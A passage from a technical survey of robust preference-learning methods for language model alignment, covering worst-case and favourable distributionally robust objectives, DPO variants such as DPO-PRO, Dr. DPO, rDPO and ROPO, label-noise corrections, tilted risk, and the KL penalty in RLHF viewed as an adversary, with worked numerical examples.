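so the expected loss is l(m) + p × m. This is a straight line in p, and its highest point is at one end. If the margin is positive, the opponent chooses p = rho. If it is negative, a reversal would lower the loss, so the opponent leaves the label alone. The worst-case loss is

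l(m) + rho × max(m, 0).

The next table applies this formula to the four comparisons with rho at 0.1. The last two columns give each comparison's pull, which is how strongly it raises its own margin during training.

| Comparison | Margin | Ordinary loss | Worst-case loss | Ordinary pull | Worst-case pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.25 | 0.1 | 0.325 | 0.095 | -0.005 |
| 2 | 1.51 | 0.2 | 0.351 | 0.181 | 0.081 |
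| 3 | 1.05 | 0.3 | 0.405 | 0.259 | 0.159 |
| 4 | -1.85 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.865 | 0.865 |

When the model agrees with the label, the penalty reduces the label's pull on the margin by rho. The pull reaches zero when the model gives the label a probability of 1 - rho, which is 0.9 here (a margin of 2.20), so no single label can make the model more than 90% confident. The first comparison is just past that point, so training lowers its margin slightly.

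The fourth comparison keeps its full pull, even if its label is a misclick. Because the other three now pull less, its share of the total rises from 62% to 78%. The KL worst case at a temperature of 1 raised that share to 90%, so the label set has a milder effect in the same direction. Label smoothing, a way of correcting for noise, by contrast adds rho × m to the loss whether m is positive or negative, so it reduces the pull of a label that contradicts the model's prediction.

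In the example of 90 annotators who want long answers and 10 who want short ones, the opponent reverses only majority labels once the model favours long answers. It can reduce their share from 0.90 to 0.90 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the model's probability for the long answer settles there. As with the KL worst case, this moves the model the wrong way if the 10 dissenting labels are misclicks. With a 55 to 45 split, the same radius could bring the majority down to 49.5%, and the model's best response is to give the two options equal probability.

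These figures depend on each comparison having its own limit. If the opponent could instead reverse 10% of the labels on average and choose which ones, it would pick those to which the model assigns the highest probability. For the four comparisons, it would reverse the first label with a probability of 0.4, which raises the mean loss by 0.225 rather than 0.12. The Wasserstein program has a shared limit like this. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (2026) also links the comparisons. It considers tables of preference probabilities close to an estimated table and looks for the policy with the highest win rate under the least favourable table.

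### Soft labels and DPO-PRO

Preference data often includes several judgements of the same pair, for example from different annotators or from a judging model asked the same question repeatedly. DPO-PRO combines these judgements into a soft label q, an estimate of the probability that a person prefers the first response. Developers can also get q from a judging model's numerical score, from the probabilities it gives to each verdict, or by applying the Bradley-Terry formula to a reward model's scores.

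For each pair, the opponent may replace q with any probability p that satisfies

(p - q)² ≤ rho × q(1 - q).

This is a chi-squared set over the two possible labels. The expected loss is again a straight line in p, so the worst case is at one end of the interval:

p = q ± square root of (rho × q(1 - q)),

cut off at 0 or 1 if it goes past them. The opponent takes the lower end if the model favours the first response and the upper end if it favours the second.

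When rho is 0.1, a soft label of 0.9 gives an interval from 0.805 to 0.995, and a soft label of 0.5 gives one from 0.342 to 0.658. The interval narrows as the votes become more one-sided.

Write m for the model's margin in favour of the first response. Unless the cut-off applies, the worst-case loss is the ordinary loss on the soft label plus

square root of (rho × q(1 - q)) × |m|.

The penalty therefore falls on confident predictions about pairs whose labels are uncertain. If the margin of each pair could be set freely, training would move the predicted probability to the point in the interval closest to 0.5. For a soft label of 0.9, that is 0.805. For any soft label between about 0.35 and 0.65, the interval contains 0.5, so the margin would be zero. A response with six votes out of ten would be treated as tied with its alternative, and one with seven would get a preference probability of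 only 0.555.

This takes almost no extra computation. The developer computes p from a formula and substitutes it for q in the usual DPO gradient. Danskin's theorem justifies treating p as fixed while differentiating, even though p depends on the model. Each pair's worst case depends only on that pair, so even a small batch gives an unbiased gradient. The total variation method of Mandal and colleagues lacks this advantage because its worst-case weights depend on the other comparisons in the batch.

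DPO-PRO adds no protection against a wrong label when a comparison has only one vote. In that case q is 0 or 1, so q(1 - q) is zero, the interval shrinks to the recorded label, and the method becomes plain DPO, even though one vote is the weakest evidence a developer can have. Comparisons with a few votes can have the same problem. If 80% of people prefer the first response, three annotators will be unanimous 52% of the time, and the method will then treat their verdict as certain.

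For data of this kind, *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* suggests replacing 1 with 1 - epsilon and 0 with epsilon, for a small epsilon, before applying the formula. With epsilon at 0.05 and rho at 0.1, the lower end of the interval for a positive label is 0.88. Every pair then gets the same penalty per unit of margin, so the penalty no longer reflects whether a comparison was close or obvious.

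DPO-PRO also depends on q being roughly right. A judging model that consistently favours long answers may give a poor long answer a soft label of 0.95. The penalty is small there because the label is close to 1. If the language model correctly prefers the short answer, the opponent raises p to 1 and training pushes harder towards the long one. DPO-PRO protects against judges' uncertainty when it shows up in q, but gives little protection against a bias they all share.

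### Labels for answers the model has just written

In online training, the language model writes two responses, a judge compares them, and the model learns from the judge's choice before writing more. Biases in the judge can build up because each round of training changes which responses the judge sees next. *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models* (Li, Gaur and Aggarwal, 2026) studies this setting. It calls the source of the preferences, such as a pool of annotators or a reward model, an "oracle".

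They assume that the oracle's preference probability differs from the ideal one by at most rho on every pair. Such errors need not be random, so an oracle that slightly favours wordy answers every time fits the assumption. The derivation is the same as for a limited chance of reversal, except that the opponent can move the probability either way. The worst-case objective is therefore the ordinary one plus

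rho × average of |m|.

The average is over pairs that the model generates. With a single recorded label, the opponent can only reduce the probability of that label, which is why the earlier penalty applied only to positive margins. The formula is exact only if the oracle's probabilities stay more than rho away from 0 and 1, which rules out very easy comparisons. If they stay between 0.1 and 0.9, no reward gap can exceed 2.2.

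Online sampling makes the penalty harder to minimise. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has two possible answers and a single parameter theta, which is the log of the odds between them. The average size of theta across generated pairs is

2 × |theta| × P(first answer) × P(second answer).

This is 0.39 when theta is 1, 0.42 when theta is 2 and only 0.07 when theta is 5. A model that nearly always gives the same answer mostly produces pairs of identical responses, which have a margin of zero. The penalty can therefore be small for a model with almost no preference or one with an extreme preference. This is undesirable in a penalty on overconfidence, although the rest of the objective also affects the trained model.

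Li and colleagues prove that, for log-linear policies with a finite set of responses, training gets close to a point where no small change helps much. They measure closeness by the squared gradient of a smoothed version of the objective. Reducing this squared gradient to e takes on the order of 1/e² judged comparisons, up to log factors. Because the objective is not convex, they do not guarantee that training finds the best solution.

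Their experiment is small and hard to interpret. They trained a policy with seven features to choose among 12 responses to each prompt, using an oracle whose preferences they shifted by up to 0.075 towards a particular style. Averaged over 10 runs, the robust method reduced the worst-case loss from 0.6960 to 0.6932 but raised the loss under the ideal oracle from 0.6923 to 0.6931. The average size of the log-ratio between two responses (the margin before multiplying by beta) fell from 0.49 to 0.0025.

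A model that has no preference between any two responses has a loss of log 2, or 0.6931, regardless of the oracle's labels. The robust policy had therefore learned almost nothing beyond its reference model, which would have had the same or a slightly lower worst-case loss without further training. The experiment confirms that the penalty makes a policy less sensitive to the oracle, but does not show that the policy can also learn useful preferences.

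### Rankings of several responses

Annotators sometimes rank four or five responses instead of comparing two. Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, extend the approach to this case. They use the Plackett-Luce model, which treats ranking as picking the best response from the whole list, then the best of those left, and so on. At each step, the probability of picking a response is the exponential of its reward divided by the sum of the exponentials of the rewards for all responses still on the list. With two responses, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

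The ambiguity set contains every distribution over orderings within a total variation of rho from the recorded ranking. Since the data contain one ranking for each list, this simply means that the recorded ranking keeps a probability of at least 1 - rho. The opponent can assign the rest as it likes, and it does the most damage by putting everything on the ordering with the highest loss:

(1 - rho) × loss of the recorded ranking + rho × loss of the worst ranking.

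For two responses, this reduces to l(m) + rho × max(m, 0).

Ten responses can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, so checking every ordering is impractical. Wu, Qian and colleagues prove that the worst ordering always runs from the lowest score to the highest. The loss of a ranking has two parts. The first is minus the sum of the scores, which is the same for every ordering. The second takes, at each step, the log of the summed exponentials of the scores of the responses not yet ranked, and adds these logs together.

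Suppose a higher-scoring response comes immediately before a lower-scoring one. Swapping them changes only which responses remain after the first of the two is removed. The higher-scoring response now stays on the list for one more step, which increases the sum at that step and so raises the loss. Repeating such swaps leads to ascending order without ever lowering the loss, so sorting the scores is enough to find the worst ranking.

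Suppose the model scores three responses 2, 1 and 0, and the annotator ranks them in that order. The recorded ranking has a loss of 0.72 and its reverse has a loss of 3.72. With rho at 0.1, the worst-case loss is 1.02. If the annotator had given the reverse ranking, it would already be the worst one, so there would be no penalty and the ranking would keep its full influence on training. The same is true of a single label that strongly contradicts the model.

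The guarantees also resemble the pairwise ones. If the lists are fixed and the reward is linear in known features, the robust objective is convex, and training gets within e of its minimum using on the order of 1/e² ranked lists. The DPO method of Mandal and colleagues needs large batches, and the corresponding number of comparisons is on the order of 1/e⁴, up to log factors. The ranking method can use small batches because the worst ordering of a list depends only on that list.

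When the model writes the lists itself, the objective is no longer convex. The guarantee then has the same form as that of Li and colleagues, and on the order of 1/e² samples are needed to approach a point where no small change improves the objective much. The bound also grows with at least the sixth power of the list's length, so going from two responses to four multiplies it by at least 64.

Total variation treats all mistakes in a ranking alike. Swapping two responses of nearly equal quality uses as much of the opponent's budget as reversing the whole list, although annotators surely make the first mistake far more often. The method therefore prepares for complete reversals of the model's current ranking. A Wasserstein set that measured distance by the number of swapped pairs would be closer to how people err. Wu, Qian and colleagues saw the clearest gains in experiments where they had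 moved a worse response to the top of every training ranking, a much more serious error than a swap between near-ties.

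## Discounting or correcting labels that are probably wrong

Worst-case methods prepare a model for people or opinions that the data may underrepresent. Annotators who click the wrong button create a different problem, because their mistakes are already in the data and do not reflect the preferences of the people who will use the model. The developer wants the model that clean labels would have produced, so it makes little sense to give the mistakes more influence.

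Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, put this argument in terms of timing. The worst-case form suits changes that happen after training, because the modeller has to commit to a model before seeing them. Contamination happens before training, so the modeller can examine the damaged data and try to repair it. They replace the ambiguity set with a "rectification set" of distributions that the data might have followed before contamination, then choose the model and the distribution together to minimise the expected loss.

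A small loss is a sensible guide to which labels are correct, because a good model's failure to fit a label is evidence that the label is wrong. Suppose that the flip rate is 0.1 and that a model's probabilities match people's true preferences. In the running example of four comparisons, with losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 2.0, the model gives the fourth label a probability of 0.14. The annotator could have held that unusual preference and recorded it correctly, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.14, or about 0.12. Or she could have held the usual preference and misclicked, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.86, or about 0.09. The chance that the label is wrong is about 42%. It is 92% for a label to which the model gives a probability of 0.01, and 1% for the first of the four comparisons.

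So the fourth label is suspect but still more likely to be right than wrong. The calculation also assumes the model's probabilities are correct, although the model learned them from the same labels.

### The favourable form

Jiang and Xie, in *Distributionally Favorable Optimization*, study the best-case form of DRO, which they call favourable:

minimise over theta the minimum over Q in U(rho) of E_Q[l(m)].

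With a KL penalty instead of a fixed radius, the inner problem is to

minimise over q: sum of q_i l_i + tau × sum of q_i log(n q_i).

The steps are the same as for the worst case, except that the sign of the loss changes. The weights are proportional to exp(-l_i/tau), and the objective becomes

-tau × log( average of exp(-l_i/tau) ).

At a temperature of 1, the four comparisons get weights of about 0.35, 0.31, 0.28 and 0.05. The objective is about 0.43, compared with 0.65 in ordinary training and 1.02 in the worst case. The fourth comparison's share of the total gradient magnitude falls from 62% to 22%.

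Other ambiguity sets lead to methods that statisticians have used for decades. If no example may have a weight above 1/k, the best case is the average of the k smallest losses. Jiang and Xie show that this gives least trimmed squares when the loss is a squared error. With k = 3, the fourth comparison gets no weight and the objective is 0.2. Conditional value-at-risk instead averages the largest losses.

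The Huber-skip estimator, which they also recover, caps each loss at a threshold. With the threshold at 1, the fourth comparison counts as a loss of 1 and has no influence on the model, because a small change in its margin doesn't change the capped loss. Huber's better-known loss grows linearly rather than quadratically for large errors, so outliers keep a limited influence. The log loss already behaves much like this, since its slope never exceeds 1, yet wrong labels can still do a lot of damage.

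Jiang and Xie designed their framework for what they call endogenous outliers, not for mislabelled data. These outliers are scenarios in which some decisions have an enormous or infinite cost, as when warehouses cannot meet demand during an extreme disruption. They expect preprocessing to detect measurement errors easily, which seems optimistic for preference labels. Their definition requires such an error to lie in a region that has zero probability under the true distribution, but the Bradley-Terry model gives every label some probability.

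The favourable form is also harder to optimise because taking the inner minimum often destroys convexity, as Jiang and Xie (2024) point out in *On Tractability, Complexity, and Mixed-Integer Convex Programming Representability of Distributionally Favorable Optimization*. If we trim one of four comparisons, for example, there are four choices of which to drop, each with its own best model, and training can settle on a poor choice. An exact solution needs a yes-or-no variable for every comparison, which is infeasible for a language model trained on hundreds of thousands of them.

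### One parameter for both directions

Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020), in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, combine the two KL forms in a single formula:

(1/t) × log( average of exp(t × l_i) ).

The number t is the tilt. A positive tilt of 1/tau gives the worst-case form at temperature tau, and a tilt of -1/tau gives the favourable form. As t approaches zero, the formula approaches the ordinary average. At the extremes, it approaches the largest loss or the smallest. The four comparisons show the whole range:

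| Tilt | Objective | Weight on the fourth comparison | Fourth comparison's share of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| -2 | 0.33 | 0.01 | 4% |
| -1 | 0.43 | 0.05 | 22% |
| -0.5 | 0.52 | 0.12 | 40% |
| 0 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 62% |
| 1 | 1.02 | 0.67 | 90% |

Li, Beirami and colleagues used a tilt of -2 in all their experiments with noisy data. In one, they predicted the biological activity of chemical compounds after replacing 40% of the training targets with random numbers. The typical error on clean test data was 2.83 with ordinary training and 1.10 with the tilt, close to the 1.07 of a model trained only on the clean examples. In a ten-class image task with 40% noise, the tilt raised accuracy from 71.9% to 76.8%. Training on only the clean labels gave 82.0%.

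Those errors were random, and Li and colleagues leave deliberate corruption to future work. The errors were also spread across different wrong answers, so no single one competed with the right answer. But a preference label has only one wrong value, so all the mistakes on similar pairs give the same wrong answer.

Aminian, Asadi and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk*, later proved guarantees for negative tilts, including when the training data contain noisy outliers. The guarantees cover unbounded losses. If the training data are clean and the losses have finite variance, their bound on the gap between the tilted training loss and the true expected loss shrinks like n^(-1/2), where n is the number of training examples.

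Tilting only has an effect when the loss is averaged over several examples. With a single example, the logarithm and exponential cancel, which leaves ordinary training whatever the tilt. *Benefits of Online Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (2025) describes how the method loses its robustness when data arrive online and proposes a modified objective that keeps the tilt. Small batches also weaken the effect, because tilting can reduce a suspicious comparison's weight only relative to others in its batch.

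### How Dr. DPO works

Wu and colleagues apply the favourable form to preference data, in a method they call Distributionally Robustifying DPO, or Dr. DPO. Their inner problem is to

maximise over Q: E_Q[h], with Q within a given divergence of the data,

where h is the log of the probability that the model gives to the recorded label, or minus the log loss. With a KL set, they arrive at the training loss

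-beta' × log( average of exp(h_i/beta') ),

which is the favourable objective with beta' as the temperature. Their code agrees with the formula, as it takes the exponential of minus each loss divided by beta'.

They illustrate the method with two comparisons, one correctly labelled with h = -0.1 and one flipped with h = -1.0. At a beta' of 0.1, their weights are 2.0 and 0.0, compared with an ordinary weight of 1.0. KLDPO, the worst-case method of Xu and colleagues, would give them weights of 0.0 and 2.0 at the same temperature. Both methods use a KL set around the preference data and are called DRO.

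Wu and colleagues nevertheless call their weights "a worst-case distribution". In an appendix, they describe the quantity that DRO maximises as "traditionally a loss, but varies in different applications". The choice matters because maximising a loss finds the distribution that the model fits worst, while maximising a log-likelihood finds the one it already fits best. A developer who took "worst-case" literally might choose Dr. DPO to protect a minority of users and end up discounting those users' labels.

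The same reversal affects the paper's theoretical guarantee. The proof bounds the expected log-likelihood from above, so it gives a lower bound on the loss under an ideal, correctly labelled distribution, but Wu and colleagues present the result as an upper bound. A low Dr. DPO loss therefore does not guarantee a low loss on correct labels.

They also argue that plain DPO is already a form of DRO that protects against poor responses in the data behind the reference model. The distribution that varies is the trained model itself, which may move within a KL radius of the reference model to find higher reward. A larger radius corresponds to a smaller beta in DPO, so they recommend a smaller beta when the reference model is less reliable. Here too, the inner step searches for the best distribution rather than the worst. The advice is reasonable because there is less reason to stay close to a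 poor reference model, but it does not depend on an adversary.

Although the worst-case label does not fit, the method has a good reason to work. Its default setting is a beta' of 1. Since exp(h) is simply the probability of the recorded label, training then maximises the average of these probabilities instead of the average of their logs. If annotators flip labels at a uniform rate epsilon, the average probability of the recorded labels is

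epsilon + (1 - 2 epsilon) × average probability of the clean labels.

The model that does best on the clean labels will also do best on the flipped ones as long as the flip rate is below one half, even if the exact rate is unknown. The argument assumes plenty of data and an average over all of it, whereas training uses batches.

However, maximising the average probability gives up on estimating how strong a preference is. Take the earlier example in which 90 annotators want long answers and 10 want short ones. For temperatures above 1, the favourable form sets the margin to

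tau/(tau - 1) × log(90/10).

At a temperature of 2, this doubles the margin from 2.20 to 4.39 and raises the model's probability that a person prefers the long answer from 0.90 to 0.988. At a temperature of 1 or below, no finite margin is best, so training keeps pushing the probability towards 1. Raising the probability is right only if the 10 labels are misclicks.

As in KLDPO, all the weights are equal when training starts, so the first updates are the same as DPO's. Dr. DPO begins to discount labels only once the model has learned enough to predict different ones.

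### Recommendation losses

Junkang Wu and several of his co-authors on Dr. DPO had used the same kind of formula in recommender systems. These systems learn a score f for each item from the items that a user has clicked, called positives, and a sample of those she has not, called negatives. A common choice is the softmax loss, which one can write as

-(average of f over positives) + tau × log( average of exp(f/tau) over negatives ).

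A high score on a negative is a mistake, so the second term gives the most weight to the worst mistakes. This term is the worst-case form with a KL set, and Wu et al. interpret the softmax loss as DRO over the negatives.

They then proposed the Bilateral Softmax Loss, which deals with accidental clicks by giving the positives a term of the same shape:

-tau × log( average of exp(f/tau) over positives ).

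The minus sign turns this term into the favourable form. A high score is correct on a positive, so the term gives the most weight to the clicks that the model already predicts well.

Suppose a user's three clicks have scores of 2, 2 and -1, and three unclicked items have scores of -2, -2 and 1. At a temperature of 1, the click with a score of -1 gets 2% of the weight among the clicks, and the unclicked item with a score of 1 gets 91% of the weight among the unclicked items. The loss therefore discounts a click that was probably accidental. But if the user never saw that unclicked item and would have liked it, the loss puts most of the weight on an item wrongly treated as a negative. Dr. DPO weights whole comparisons much as this loss weights clicks.

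### Correcting for a known flip rate

A developer who knows the flip rate can correct the loss without deciding which labels look suspicious. The oldest adjustment for DPO is label smoothing, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023 as conservative DPO, or cDPO. It trains on a mixture of the recorded label and its reverse:

(1 - epsilon) l(m) + epsilon l(-m) = l(m) + epsilon × m.

With label smoothing, the loss on a single label is lowest when the model gives that label a probability of 1 - epsilon, so no label can drive the margin to infinity. But smoothing does not undo the flips. Suppose that 90% of people prefer A and a flip rate of 0.2 lowers A's share of the labels to 74%. Ordinary training fits 0.74. Label smoothing with epsilon = 0.2 has the same effect on average as flipping the recorded labels again at that rate, so it fits 0.8 × 0.74 + 0.2 × 0.26 = 0.64, which is further from the true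 0.9.

Chowdhury and colleagues derive cDPO as a simplification of a loss that builds the flips into the Bradley-Terry model:

-log( (1 - epsilon) P(recorded label) + epsilon P(reverse label) ).

This loss discounts suspicious labels. With a flip rate of 0.1, the fourth comparison's pull on its margin falls from 0.86 to 0.45, in line with the 42% chance that its label is wrong. Chowdhury and colleagues reject both this loss and label smoothing as biased, because averaging either one over the possible flips does not give the clean loss. The criticism matters less for this loss, because minimising it still recovers the true preference of 0.9 if the flip rate is right and there are enough labels.

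Their alternative, robust DPO or rDPO, applies an idea that Natarajan and others published in 2013 for classification with noisy labels. It subtracts the loss on the reversed label:

[(1 - epsilon) l(m) - epsilon l(-m)] / (1 - 2 epsilon).

The following calculation shows why this works for a pair whose correct label has a margin of m. With probability 1 - epsilon, the recorded label is correct and the numerator is (1 - epsilon) l(m) - epsilon l(-m). With probability epsilon, it is reversed and the numerator is (1 - epsilon) l(-m) - epsilon l(m). When the two numerators are averaged, weighted by their probabilities, the l(-m) terms cancel, leaving (1 - 2 epsilon) l(m). Dividing by 1 - 2 epsilon gives the loss on the correct label.

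Because l(-m) = l(m) + m, the rDPO loss simplifies to

l(m) - epsilon/(1 - 2 epsilon) × m.

Label smoothing and rDPO are both meant to handle flipped labels, but label smoothing adds a multiple of the margin to the loss, while rDPO subtracts a multiple of the margin. The next table shows what several methods would fit when 74% of labels favour A, if the margin could take any value.

| Method | Setting | Fitted probability of preferring A |
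|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | 0.74 |
| KL worst case | temperature 1 | 0.63 |
| Label smoothing | epsilon 0.2 | 0.64 |
| KL favourable form | temperature 2 | 0.89 |
| KL favourable form | temperature 1 | approaches 1 |
| rDPO | epsilon 0.2 | 0.90 |

The favourable form comes close at a temperature of 2 partly by luck. With the same settings, it would give 0.94 for a true preference of 0.99. If nobody had misclicked and 26% of people really preferred B, ordinary training would be the only method in the table to give the right answer.

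rDPO never works out which labels are wrong. As Chowdhury and colleagues point out, it pulls harder than DPO on every recorded label, including the flipped ones, where it pulls in the wrong direction. It relies on the correct labels to outnumber them. This makes it noisy when the flip rate is high. At an epsilon of 0.4, the loss is 3 l(m) - 2 l(-m), which comes to -4.4 for the first of the four comparisons and 5.7 for the fourth. The variance that flips add to the loss on a pair is 0.14 m² at a flip rate of 0.1 and 6 m² at 0.4.

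Chowdhury and colleagues prove that, for log-linear policies and well-covered features, the error in the parameters shrinks like √(d/n) / (1 − 2ε), where ε is the flip rate. Matching the accuracy of DPO on clean labels therefore takes roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as much data, which is 1.6 times as much at a flip rate of 0.1, 2.8 at 0.2 and 25 at 0.4.

The correction can fail with a large model. At an epsilon of 0.4, the loss on a single pair keeps falling by about 2 for every unit added to its margin, with no lower limit. When many comparisons share the same parameters, raising the margin of a wrong label lowers the margins of similar pairs with correct labels, and the errors cancel. A language model that can memorise each pair separately doesn't have this trade-off, so it can lower its training loss indefinitely by fitting every label. The proofs exclude this case by limiting the size of the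 parameters.

Stopping training early should help, since a model takes time to memorise wrong labels. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li analyse DPO and related losses after a limited number of training steps, rather than at convergence, and describe how performance on new data declines as noise increases.

Another weakness of rDPO is that it needs a value for the flip rate, epsilon. The theory assumes the rate is known, but in practice Chowdhury and colleagues tune it by cross-validation. If epsilon is set too high, the margin can grow without limit. For example, if the true probability of preferring A is 0.9 and the flip rate is 0.1, 82% of the labels favour A. Setting epsilon to 0.2 makes rDPO fit a probability of (0.82 - 0.2)/0.6, or 1.03, and because this exceeds 1, the margin keeps growing. Wu and colleagues object that estimating the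 noise takes extra computation and may not capture its complexity, which is one reason they use reweighting instead.

### Filtering with ROPO

*ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) combines trimming with a loss that discounts suspicious labels. It gives each comparison a weight between 0 and 1 and minimises the weighted loss over both the weights and the model. The weights must add up to 1 - rho times the number of comparisons, where rho is the proportion to discard. The best weights are 1 for the comparisons with the smallest losses and 0 for the rest, so this is the trimming version of the favourable form. The algorithm alternates between training the model with the weights fixed and choosing the weights with the model fixed. Neither step can raise the objective, so its value is guaranteed to converge, but the algorithm may not find the best set of comparisons to keep.

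ROPO's loss does not require the flip rate, but the developer must still choose rho, and a sensible choice depends on how many labels are wrong. Liang and colleagues cite studies that found noise levels of 20% to 40% in preference data.

Filtering by loss works only if wrong labels have larger losses than correct ones, and Liang and colleagues show that DPO separates the two poorly before training has converged. Flipped labels pull the best-fitting probabilities towards 0.5, so correct and wrong labels have similar losses. With a flip rate of 0.3 and a true preference probability of 0.6, the best-fitting probabilities are 0.54 for a correct label and 0.46 for a wrong one. The wrong label is guaranteed to have the larger loss only if the model's predictions are within 4 percentage points of those values.

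They therefore change how strongly each comparison pulls on its margin. If p is the probability that the model gives to the recorded label, DPO's pull is 1 - p. ROPO uses

4 alpha/(1 + alpha)² × (1 - p)(1 + alpha × p).

The first factor keeps the largest pull at 1. For any alpha above 1, the pull peaks at p = (alpha - 1)/(2 alpha) and falls as the disagreement grows beyond that point. When alpha is 5, the pull peaks at a probability of 0.4, and a label with a probability near zero has a pull of 0.56, compared with 1 in DPO.

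Multiplying out the brackets gives (1 - p) + alpha × p(1 - p). The first term is DPO's pull, and p(1 - p) is the relative pull of each comparison in Dr. DPO at its default temperature of 1. ROPO's loss therefore blends DPO with the favourable form, and alpha sets the proportions. At an alpha of 5, the fourth comparison has 35% of the total pull, compared with 62% in DPO and 22% in Dr. DPO.

### Hard pairs with correct labels

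A large loss may mean that either the label or the model is wrong. Some comparisons are hard because they need specialist knowledge, because their subject is rare in the data, or because most annotators share a bias that a careful one has avoided. Discounting labels with large losses removes these comparisons along with the misclicks, even though the model may have the most to learn from them.

The mistake can also reinforce itself, because under these methods a correct label has less influence when the model confidently rejects it. When the model gives a correct label a probability of 0.01, DPO weights its gradient by 0.99. In Dr. DPO at the default temperature, the relative weight p(1 - p) is 0.01, compared with 0.25 for a label with a probability of 0.5. Trimming goes further and removes a discarded pair's influence entirely until the next round of filtering. If 70% of annotators favour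 long answers regardless of quality, the model will learn that preference early in training, and the method will then treat the other annotators' conflicting labels as noise.

Chan, Van Parys and Bennouna (2024), in *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics*, explain why no choice of loss can remove the problem. If the clean distribution could be anything, nothing distinguishes an error from a genuine but unusual observation. Removing outliers therefore requires an assumption about clean data, such as that they follow a normal distribution. In preference learning, this assumption comes from the reward model. A linear reward with a dozen features cannot fit isolated unusual labels, so a large loss shows that a label conflicts with a pattern across many others. A large network could eventually fit nearly any label, and its losses depend partly on how long it has trained.

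Some methods try to keep the useful hard cases. ROPO uses rejection sampling (generating responses and keeping only some of them) to recover part of the information in the prompts it has discarded. This can restore the topic of a discarded prompt, but not the annotator's judgement about the original pair of responses.

*DORO* (2021) first sets aside the examples with the largest losses as likely outliers, then applies the worst-case form to the rest. If it drops the fourth comparison and uses a KL set at a temperature of 1, the other three get weights of 0.30, 0.33 and 0.37, so the model concentrates on moderately hard cases. Jiang and Xie also combine the two forms, by selecting the most favourable examples and putting a Wasserstein set around them. Both methods fail a minority smaller than the share they discard. In the example of long and short answers, removing the 10% of examples with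 the largest losses removes everyone who wants short answers.

Li and colleagues describe a version of tilting for data with group labels, which uses a negative tilt within each group and a positive one across groups. Suppose the first two comparisons come from one group and the last two from another. With a tilt of -2 inside the groups, the second group's loss is 0.63 instead of 1.15, and the third comparison gets 97% of that group's weight. The positive tilt then gives that group more weight relative to the other. An isolated error loses most of its influence while the group stays protected, provided that the developer knows who belongs to the group and most of its labels are right.

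## Choosing a policy when the learned reward itself is uncertain

All the methods so far change what a model learns from the labels. Other researchers accept that the learned reward will be wrong in places, whatever the cause, and add protection at the next stage, when a developer trains a policy to maximise that reward. A policy is the rule by which a language model assigns probabilities to responses.

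An error in a learned reward does little harm until someone optimises a policy against it. Suppose that 100 responses to a prompt are equally good, and that the reward model's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A response picked at random has an average error of zero, but the highest-scoring one is overrated by about 2.5 on average. This overestimate grows with the number of responses searched. Training makes the problem worse because the policy drifts towards responses unlike those in the reward model's data. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) describes this as a feedback loop that amplifies the reward model's errors.

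*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) starts from a 2023 demonstration by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton. As the policy in that demonstration moved away from the initial model, its score on the reward it was trained to maximise kept rising, but its score from a stronger reward model, which stood in for the true reward, rose and then fell.

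### The KL penalty as an opponent

RLHF already has a safeguard against this, because its second stage maximises expected reward minus beta times the KL divergence from a reference model. The Donsker-Varadhan formula, a standard result about KL divergence, turns that objective into a worst case over rewards:

E_pi[r] - beta × KL(pi, pi_ref) = minimum over D of: E_pi[r - D] + beta × log E_ref[exp(D/beta)].

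Here D is the amount an opponent subtracts from the reward of each response, so a negative D raises the reward. The first term is the policy's expected reward after these changes. The second term penalises the opponent for making them, by an amount that depends on how often the reference model produces each response.

For a given policy, the worst change is

D = beta × log(pi(y|x) / pi_ref(y|x)),

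as Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, derive. Substituting it into the formula makes exp(D/beta) equal to pi/pi_ref. The average of that ratio under the reference model is 1, so the price is zero and only the penalised reward remains. The expression for D is also the one that DPO uses as its reward. At the best policy, the opponent therefore cancels every difference in reward between responses.

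If two responses have estimated rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, the reference model produces each half the time, and beta is 0.1, then the best policy produces the first response 73% of the time. The opponent lowers the first reward by 0.038 and raises the second by 0.062, which leaves both at 0.962. Brekelmans and colleagues call this equality the indifference condition, a familiar property of equilibria in game theory.

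Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, prove a more general result that covers many penalties besides KL. The policy that maximises the penalised objective is also optimal, without any penalty, for the worst-case reward. This guarantee can be weak, because when both responses have a reward of 0.962, every policy is optimal.

With beta at 0.1, lowering the reward of a single response by 1 counts 0.93 against the opponent if the reference model produces that response half the time, but only 0.002 if the model produces it once in a million times. The penalty therefore protects well against high scores for strange responses, where a reward model has the least data.

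It gives much less protection when the reward is wrong about ordinary responses, which may happen when labelling errors are systematic. Suppose biased labels give the worse of two common responses a reward of 2 and the better one a reward of 1. With the same even reference model and beta at 0.1, the policy produces the worse response 99.995% of the time. Brekelmans and colleagues show that the policy's guarantee covers only changes for which the reference model's average of exp(D/beta) is at most 1. Covering an overestimate of 0.3 on a response that the reference model produces half the time would require a beta of at least 0.43.

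The choice of penalty also affects this interpretation. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, studied policies trained with a bonus for randomness (entropy) instead of a KL penalty. They proved that this objective is equivalent to a worst case over a set of rewards, but the set depends on the policy and excludes the reward used in training. Their analysis also suggested that a larger bonus could make a policy less robust.

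Brekelmans and colleagues trace these odd results to the constant by which the entropy bonus differs from a KL penalty with a uniform reference model. Both lead to the same policy, but the constant raises the value that the opponent has to match, and in the entropy version the opponent can only increase rewards. With the KL penalty, the opponent can again choose the original reward, and a stronger penalty gives more robustness.

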